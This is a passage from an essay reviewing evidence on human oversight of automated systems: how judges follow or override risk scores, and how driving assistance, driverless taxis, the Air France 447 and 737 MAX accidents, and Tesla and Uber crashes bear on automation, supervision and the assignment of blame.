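The recommendation followed automatically from the rating, so a judge who wanted only a prediction had no reason to decide differently because of it. Albright attributes the change to reduced liability, since a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with its designers if a released defendant commits a crime. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had none of the listed risk factors, even though a prediction was hardly necessary in those cases.

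The theory fits the results, but so do other explanations. Judges may have treated the recommendation as an instruction from the state, or learned from it how much risk the state considered acceptable. Comparing judges who soon faced re-election with those who didn't would help distinguish between these explanations, because fear of blame should affect the first group more.

Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum sentence that the guidelines recommended, and offenders who scored just above a cut-off did get longer sentences. But sentences for rape fell overall after the state introduced the score. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended, so a low score may have made leniency safer for them. Albright also cites a study of US immigration detention in which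 releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations, although the underlying predictions changed at the same time.

Feeling less responsible for a decision can be useful in court, although it looked like a danger in the delegation experiments. If fear of blame makes judges too harsh, being able to put some of the blame on a lenient recommendation brings them closer to the decision they would make without that fear. Sharing the blame could also make it easier for judges to follow a harsh recommendation they think is wrong, so the effect on outcomes depends on what the formula recommends.

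### Overrides elsewhere

Ben Green and Yiling Chen avoided the selection problem in a 2019 experiment by using past defendants whose outcomes were known because they had all been released before trial. They asked online workers to predict each defendant's behaviour, with or without a risk score. Even when the workers could see the score, they predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the scores also led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones. The workers had no legal training and no responsibility for anyone's freedom, so this is weaker evidence about judges than the court records.

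Results from parole are more encouraging. Richard Berk concluded in a 2017 study of Pennsylvania's parole board that machine-learning forecasts left the release rate unchanged but altered which prisoners the board released, and that rearrests fell, though the study wasn't a randomised trial. The forecasts predict whether a prisoner will offend again, which is also a parole board's basic question, so a board may have fewer reasons than a sentencing judge to disregard them.

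In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a score that helps them decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, which gave researchers a rare chance to test whether people can spot a bad score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the family. People hope human discretion will catch errors like these, but an average override rate would not show whether it does.

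In other fields, too, overrides can reflect either poor judgment or useful knowledge. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who more often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't apply.

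### What a prediction leaves out

Even a perfect risk score would not be enough for a judge to decide whether to require bail. Suppose that two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest if they are released without bail. Cash bail would reduce the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. Imai and colleagues point out that a conventional score can't distinguish the two, because it predicts only what happens without bail. It also can't identify defendants whom bail would make more likely to be rearrested, for example because they would lose a job that kept them out of trouble.

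Risk scores are trained on records of arrests and convictions, and Stevenson and Doleac note that a criminal record can reflect unequal policing as well as a person's conduct. A judge who overrides such a score may lower measured accuracy and still treat the defendant more fairly, but a judge's own prejudice could also lower measured accuracy.

Imai and colleagues propose assigning explicit weights to the harms of cash bail, crime and needless detention, then comparing arrangements using those weights. In the Utah trial, the best arrangement depends on the weights chosen. Judges who saw the PSA required cash bail less often, so the case for showing it to them is stronger the more harm one thinks cash bail does. Someone who thinks cash bail does little harm could conclude from the same trial that judges should decide without the PSA.

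## Road studies and crash statistics for driving assistance

Driving assistance systems act directly, and a driver may have only a few seconds to override them, whereas a formula used in court gives advice that a judge can choose not to follow. The two main kinds are automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driver driving and applies the brakes only when a collision looks imminent, and partial driving automation, which steers and controls the car's speed continuously while the driver watches.

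Comparing emergency braking with partial automation is the nearest road equivalent of comparing a fixed rule with limited discretion, though the match is loose. Emergency braking has to interpret radar or camera signals before it can act, and keeping a car in the middle of its lane involves little that most people would call judgment. Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking as well, so studies measure what partial automation adds to a car that already has the emergency features.

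Most drivers leave front crash prevention on but use partial automation only occasionally. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, reports that front crash prevention was switched on in 93% of the cars that researchers checked at dealerships. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites a trial in which drivers used Volvo's partial automation for between 8% and 20% of their freeway miles on average, depending on the version. One driver used it for 0.2% of their freeway miles and another for 65%.

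### Insurance claims and crash records

Most of the American evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). HLDI found that claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking than for Rogues without them (IIHS, 2024). It found no further benefit from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, or from ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, which adds lane centring.

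For 2013–17 BMWs, warning and braking systems reduced these claims by 13%, and the reduction was 25% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation again added no significant reduction. The larger reduction with cruise control may be due to better braking, since Cicchino found that BMWs with cruise control also had better emergency braking systems. On some models, those systems worked at any speed, while the basic version stopped working above 35 mph.

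Insurance claims include many car-park bumps that partial automation was never meant to prevent. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on freeways and similar roads. Per mile driven, Nissan Rogues with warning and braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than Rogues with neither, and those that also had partial automation did so 62% less often.

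On those figures alone, partial automation seems to prevent about a quarter of the rear-end crashes that emergency braking misses. But Cicchino also looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where few drivers use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The table compares Rogues that had partial automation with those that had only the relevant emergency features.

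| Type of crash | Difference on freeways | Difference on slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle in front | 26% fewer (margin of error 0% to 45%) | 43% fewer (20% to 59%) |
| Leaving the lane | 25% fewer (0% to 44%) | 31% fewer (7% to 49%) |

A system that is switched off can't prevent crashes, so some other factor involving these cars or their owners must explain most of the gap on slow roads. That factor probably affects freeway crashes too. This is confounding, in which a third factor produces an apparent link between two things. For example, people who pay extra for partial automation may be more careful drivers.

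Headlights might also explain the gap, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones. On freeways, the gap in lane-departure crashes was 43% in the dark and, according to Moore's figures, only 13% in daylight. But in other IIHS research, better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so they can't account for the whole gap.

The slow roads can also serve as a rough baseline. If the cars and their owners alone bring rear-end crashes down to 0.57 of the usual rate, then a freeway rate of 0.74 is higher than expected:

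$$\frac{0.74}{0.57} \approx 1.3.$$

Taken literally, the estimates imply that partial automation increased rear-end crashes on freeways by 30%. But the margin of error, treating the two estimates as independent, runs from about 17% fewer crashes to twice as many. The increase could also reflect where people drove, because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not which roads they used. If buyers of partial automation do more of their driving on freeways, they will have more freeway crashes and fewer slow-road crashes for the same total mileage, even if the system has no effect.

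The Nissan records therefore can't show whether partial automation helps or harms. The BMW records showed no significant difference in lane-departure crashes, and Cicchino cites a study of General Motors' Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference either. Even an excellent system would have little effect on the total number of crashes. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates. A system that drivers used half the time on those roads could prevent at most 3% of police-reported crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of these.

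#### Newer cars

The cars in these studies were five to eleven years old in 2024, so newer systems may do better. But in 2026 Jessica Jermakian, IIHS's head of vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." She added in the same Motor1 article, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, that it is also the type that seems to distract people most.

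Emergency features have meanwhile kept improving. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (IIHS, 2026) describes an HLDI study of 2015–23 Mazdas. Emergency braking alone reduced property damage claims by 13%, and the largest bundle of features reduced them by 39%. That bundle added features such as pedestrian detection and automatic braking in reverse, most of which act only in particular situations. It also came on newer cars with better versions of the older features, so the added features don't account for all of the 26-point difference.

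### A month with the system

If partial automation makes drivers less attentive, it could cause as many crashes as it prevents. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvos to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each and filmed them driving on freeways. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on distracting tasks, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

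| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, drivers started out less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and ended the month more distracted. This is consistent with drivers growing complacent as a system proves reliable. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. Its drivers drove more on freeways, and their training had emphasised the technology's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. The study design can't separate the effects of the training, the software and differences between the drivers.

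The percentages are less reliable than they appear. Group B's 24.7% comes from a combined total of about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist by ten people. The difference in total distraction between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant only for group B in the second fortnight and group C in the first.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports, after a correction to the data, that ten Volvo drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. In the later analysis, group A drove with Pilot Assist for about an hour in the second fortnight and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or just under four minutes. Group B almost never took both hands off.

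Drivers also chose when to turn the system on, so some may have used Pilot Assist because they already planned to do something distracting, such as eating a sandwich. They might still be safer than drivers who eat while steering, so more distraction doesn't necessarily mean more crashes.

#### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Partial automation systems issue reminders to keep drivers attentive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of how 14 people responded to such reminders during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by detecting small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, then gave louder and more urgent alerts, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

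The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, they had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. They usually responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and a single driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. Around the time of each reminder, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more than before. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to reset the timer by nudging the wheel. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

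Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common this is, and the study didn't measure crashes. But the weakness doesn't depend on the sample size, because the sensor measured force on the wheel, which drivers can apply without paying attention.

### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

Nudging the steering wheel would be less likely to fool a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether watching the road is enough to avoid a crash. Volvo Cars employed most of the researchers. On a Swedish test track, 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat secretly helped control it. The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes without trouble, at up to 70 km/h. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a garbage bag or a balloon made to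 look like a stationary car.

The automated car did not brake or warn the driver, who had about three seconds to act. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. They had received instructions explaining that the system might not react to objects in the lane. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and, where the rules required it, their hands on the wheel.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the videos in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel reacted no sooner than the others, and some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel. In interviews after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

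Only people who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, they rated their trust afterward, and someone who has just driven into a balloon car has a reason to say they trusted the system. None of the 76 participants met the obstacle while driving manually, so the 28% who crashed may include people who would have hit it anyway. People may also have felt safer on a test track with a safety driver aboard than they would on a public road. Still, most drivers steering for themselves would surely avoid a stationary car straight ahead, and the crash rate was similar for the car and the bag.

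People can also fail to override a fixed rule. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study of 32 drivers. When partial automation reached its limits in a bend, none of them stayed in their lane. When emergency braking activated for no reason, 25 failed to cancel it by pressing the accelerator, even though the researchers had told half of the 32 drivers about the system beforehand. On real roads, drivers have to be ready more often with partial automation, which may need correcting at any moment it is on, than with emergency braking, which needs correcting only on the rare occasions when it brakes by mistake.

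### Keeping the driver involved

One remedy is to let the driver steer without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow small steering adjustments within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car if the driver steers. The users watched videos of their car overtaking a pickup truck with a trailer. When the truck was steady but close, users whose systems allowed steering adjustments were 40% less likely to expect to overtake it without touching the wheel. When it was weaving, they were 48% less likely.

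The result makes sense because drivers may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time. Including one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel on each side helps make the comparison fair. But Ford and Nissan owners may differ from Tesla and General Motors owners in other ways, and survey answers don't always match what people do.

Camera monitoring is the other main remedy. In 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial automation systems. Moore writes that IIHS wants safeguards including cameras that check both the driver's gaze and hands, two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, and an emergency slowdown within 35 seconds if the driver doesn't respond. IIHS rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work*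 (2024).

Some systems reacted much faster than others. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes a test driver who deliberately looked away while holding a foam block in both hands. Lexus's Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16 seconds. Seven other systems didn't give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

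These ratings measure whether the safeguards work as designed, not whether they prevent crashes. In the Mazda study, adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers did not reduce claims further, though the alert started working only after about 20 minutes at higher speeds. Cameras should detect a driver reading a phone, but the drivers on the Swedish test track would have passed a camera check because they were looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to act.

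De Winter, of Delft University of Technology, and fellow researchers have used a simulator to test a more radical design that reverses the roles. The person drives, and automation takes over only if an eye-tracker detects distraction. The car doesn't announce when the backup is active, so that drivers can't rely on it. Like emergency braking, this design keeps the person driving and leaves the monitoring, which people do badly, to the machine.

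### Driverless taxis

If supervision is the weak point, a car that needs no supervisor might be safer. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million miles of Waymo's driverless operation between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same four urban areas, excluding freeways. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

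Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure was based on two crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front only twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or on the phone, so a sober and attentive driver would be a tougher comparison.

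#### Which crashes and which miles

Waymo's result depends on which crashes count. Federal rules at the time required driverless car companies to report even trivial contact, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads, 64 met that standard. With all 372 included, Waymo's rate would be about 7.4 per million miles, or 83% higher than the human rate. Leaving out the trivial crashes is clearly right, but it moves Waymo's rate from well above the human rate to well below it.

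The choice of roads matters just as much. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles that Americans drove but had only 10% of the crashes. Their crash rate compared with that of all other roads was therefore

$$\frac{10/26}{90/74} \approx 0.32.$$

A system that had no effect on crashes would appear to reduce them by 68% if people used it only on interstates. Waymo's advantage is also 68%, by coincidence, but Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from both sides of that comparison.

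From 2018, Tesla reported the average number of miles between crashes with Autopilot on and with it off, without adjusting for drivers' tendency to use such systems mostly on freeways. Goodall (2023) argues in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* that crash rates like these mean little without consistent definitions of crashes and mileage. After adjusting for the amount of freeway driving, he found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla also changed its categories and revised its past figures in January 2022.

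Regulators have also made mistakes with mileage data. In 2017, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, announced that crashes severe enough to set off airbags had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company introduced automatic steering. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's* describes how critics sued to obtain the data, repeated the analysis and concluded that problems with the mileage records undermined the claim.

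#### Whether the middle is the worst place to be

Emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, and Waymo's driverless cars have about a third as many crashes as people do, but partial automation has not been reliably shown to add any benefit. The crash records don't establish that harm peaks at intermediate levels of automation. They don't prove that partial automation does harm, and Nissan Rogues with it still crashed less than Rogues with no assistance. Waymo's taxis also differ from a Rogue in much more than the lack of a supervisor. They have far more capable technology, and in the years covered they carried passengers on city streets, whereas partial automation is mainly for freeways.

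A fair test would compare the same automation on the same roads with and without a person supervising it. Waymo has operated both ways, and of its 89 crashes that a person would probably have reported, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 with a human supervisor. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and Waymo publishes it only for driverless trips. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate whether its cars crashed more or less often with a person watching. Other companies don't publish comparable figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, but that method can't show which crash more often.

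## Accident investigations in cars and aircraft

Accident investigators can often work out what a driver was thinking and why a car behaved as it did, which crash rates seldom show. They use recorders, interviews and company documents to put events in order, sometimes to a fraction of a second, and to make a reasonable case for what each person believed at the time. But they can't say how often the same arrangement works, because they don't investigate the trips that end safely. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that since 2016 NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was in use, with about two dozen deaths. Because the agency doesn't pick crashes at random, these figures don't show how often such crashes are fatal.

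Investigators also can't easily know what would have happened otherwise. They can simulate an aircraft with different control inputs, but they can't rerun the flight with another crew.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

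The captain was on a rest break, and one of the two copilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the speed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds. In the BEA's simulation of the first minute with no one touching the controls, the aircraft rolled gradually to one side but hardly changed altitude.

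#### Modes and mode confusion

An autopilot mode is a setting that determines what the automation does, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a fixed rate. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes one mode is active when another mode is active. Commands and warnings then mean something different from what the pilot thinks.

The A330's flight director, a pair of bars on the pilots' displays that show which way to steer, vanished when the speed readings failed. Before the failure, the bars had guided the pilots to hold their altitude. When they reappeared just before the long stall warning, they were in a different mode, guiding the pilots to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Neither copilot called out the change, and the BEA thinks the one flying probably followed the bars, perhaps believing that they would keep the aircraft level. The flight recorder did not store the position of the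 bars, so this account is a reconstruction.

The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which computers prevent a stall, to "alternate law", in which they don't. The other copilot read this out, but the one flying may still have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall. The stall warning was misleading because the system discarded its readings of the wings' angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and restarted when the copilot lowered the nose. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up again, and the warning stopped.

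#### Whether another crew would have done the same

The BEA examined 13 other flights on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, but every aircraft stayed within safe limits. None of the crews appears to have used the official procedure for unreliable speed readings, and crews who heard the stall warning often doubted it. The flight that crashed therefore differed from these in its long climb, but not in its crew's failure to use the procedure. The BEA chose the 13 flights because it had records of them, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do show that a surprised crew could usually cope.

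The copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane. They had had little chance to learn the skill, so the accident is not a case of deskilling. The autopilot also had no discretion in the sense of weighing one case against another. The accident is evidence about handover, which Gaube and colleagues consider the least demanding form of oversight. Handover can still be very demanding if the system doesn't explain why it is handing over. The A330's computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but the crew received no message saying so.

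### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tend to push the nose further up when it is already high. Boeing added an automatic function, MCAS, to counteract this by adjusting the horizontal tail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down if the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and either of two sensors showed the wings at too steep an angle to the air. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high. Two other switches could cut off the motor that moved the tail.

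MCAS followed a fixed rule and operated as programmed. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but the last few only partly, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a similar fault caused the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157. Its pilots used the cut-off switches, but the tail still forced the nose down and they had to keep pulling against it. Recorder data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before the crash, and that MCAS acted once more.

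#### Relying on the pilot in the safety assessment

When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted without cause, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, correct it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots faced none of the other alarms that such a fault sets off. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall and messages showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

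Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". These ratings determine how much protection a design must have, so by assuming that a person would step in promptly, Boeing could justify a system with fewer safeguards. Relying on human oversight in this way can make things worse more directly than any loss of attention, because the assumption affects the design before a pilot uses it.

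The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but a different crew landed it safely. The crew countered several pushes before the captain used the cut-off switches to turn off the motor. The captain then turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. So the pilots' override could work, but even this crew did not respond as promptly as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights responded in different ways, none of which matched the assumptions in the safety assessment.

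Pilots can learn where a fixed rule fails only if they know the rule exists, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual that the Lion Air crews used. The planned changes added more rules. Shepardson (2019) reports that under them, MCAS could not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could operate only once unless the problem was completely resolved.

### Early deaths in Williston and Tempe

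In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, Joshua Brown's Tesla was on Autopilot, with the speed set to 74 mph, when it drove into the side of a lorry turning across its path. EHS Today reports that he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was in use. Autopilot detected hands by the force on the wheel, so a light grip may not have counted. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* reports that the car's automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that Brown took no action either.

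The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods. It reached almost the same conclusion about a later death in Delray Beach, Florida, and in that case also criticised Tesla for failing to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

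In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road after dark with her bicycle. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Fortune (2019) reports that the software's designers had not programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The operator, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph and was about 35 centimetres from Herzberg.

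The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their complacency. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

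One of those decisions comes close to replacing a fixed rule with discretion. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both were off while Uber's system drove, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). Uber was relying on its own software and a person instead. The Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, although Tesla's had failed to react in Williston.

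### The Autopilot recall

The Williston crash led NHTSA to open its first defect investigation of Autopilot, which ended in January 2017 without identifying a defect. That investigation also produced the disputed figure of an almost 40% fall in crashes that deployed airbags. NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. The second investigation led to the December 2023 recall of 2 million cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers' attention.

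NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. If a driver's inattention is foreseeable, the manufacturer should design for it. NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough, since cars with the update were still crashing.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has since extended its investigations to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision. In October 2025 it began investigating 2.88 million cars after a series of crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it stepped up a separate investigation of 3.2 million cars, out of concern that the system might not detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it.

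#### What the crash filings leave out

Carmakers must report serious crashes that involve driver assistance to NHTSA, but the public versions of these reports can be heavily redacted. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Tesla had stopped in a live freeway lane, another vehicle hit it from behind and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla verified in its reports that driver assistance was engaged. It redacted the description of the crash, the software version and the field about the system's operating area as confidential business information.

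Without those details, outsiders can't tell why the cars stopped. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or it may have stopped as designed because a sleeping or ill driver didn't answer its alerts. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths and, again, redactions in the federal records. The BEA, by contrast, published an almost second-by-second reconstruction of the Air France flight.

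### The Texas house crash

Describing a driving system as "engaged" can also mislead, because the driver may have been overriding it. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that automated driving assistance had been engaged. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving, replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had reached 73 mph.

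In July, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Tesla had said so, and though it had an obvious interest in the claim, it was right. The driver may have been telling the truth too, because pressing the accelerator takes over the car's speed without necessarily switching the system off. Anyone who had only a redacted filing with the word "engaged" could easily have blamed the software.

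The finding doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal. People in ordinary cars sometimes mistake the accelerator for the brake, and a driver who had been leaving the pedals to the car might be more likely to do so. That is speculation, though, and a poor reason to count the crash as a failure of automation.

### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often mistakenly blame an accident on the nearest human operator, who may have had only limited control over what the system did. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

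Elish developed the idea partly from the Air France 447 case, so that case can illustrate the idea but is not an independent test of it. The evidence from the other cases is mixed.

| Case | What the person could do | Where responsibility went |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Fly by hand, with confusing information | The BEA cited the crew's actions, but also training, displays and failure to learn from earlier incidents |
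| 737 MAX | Counter MCAS or cut off the motor | The NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions and the guidance that allowed them |
| Williston | Brake or steer at any time | The NTSB cited both drivers, with Autopilot's design contributing |
| Tempe | Brake or steer at any time | The NTSB cited the operator, with Uber's failings contributing |
| Katy, Texas | Release the accelerator | The NTSB confirmed that the driver had overridden the system |

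Boeing's public response to the 737 MAX accidents fits the theory. Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing's position was that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The NTSB did not accept that assumption and said its recommendations were not a criticism of the pilots. So a company may try to shift blame to the operator, but official investigators may not agree.

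Tempe fits better, mainly because of the criminal case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Only the operator in the driver's seat faced criminal charges, although the NTSB had spread responsibility across a whole organisation. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Whether the Uber safety driver had "limited control" depends on what counts as control. She could have braked at any moment, and she chose to watch her phone. But few people can watch a car drive itself for hours and stay ready to act within a second or two, and Uber knew, or should have known, that it was asking for this. It therefore seems more sensible to divide responsibility than to blame one party.

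#### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided responsibility for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. McGee's Tesla went through a junction at about 62 mph with Autopilot on while he bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

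Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The driver in Katy overrode the system in the same way. But the plaintiffs in McGee's case said that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for, much as the NTSB had said after Delray Beach. Even when a driver overrides the system and controls the car's speed, the manufacturer may have encouraged the driver to look away.

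The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation against Tesla, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict doesn't fit the moral crumple zone well. McGee had the most control and received the largest share of the responsibility, but Tesla still faces about $243 million in damages.

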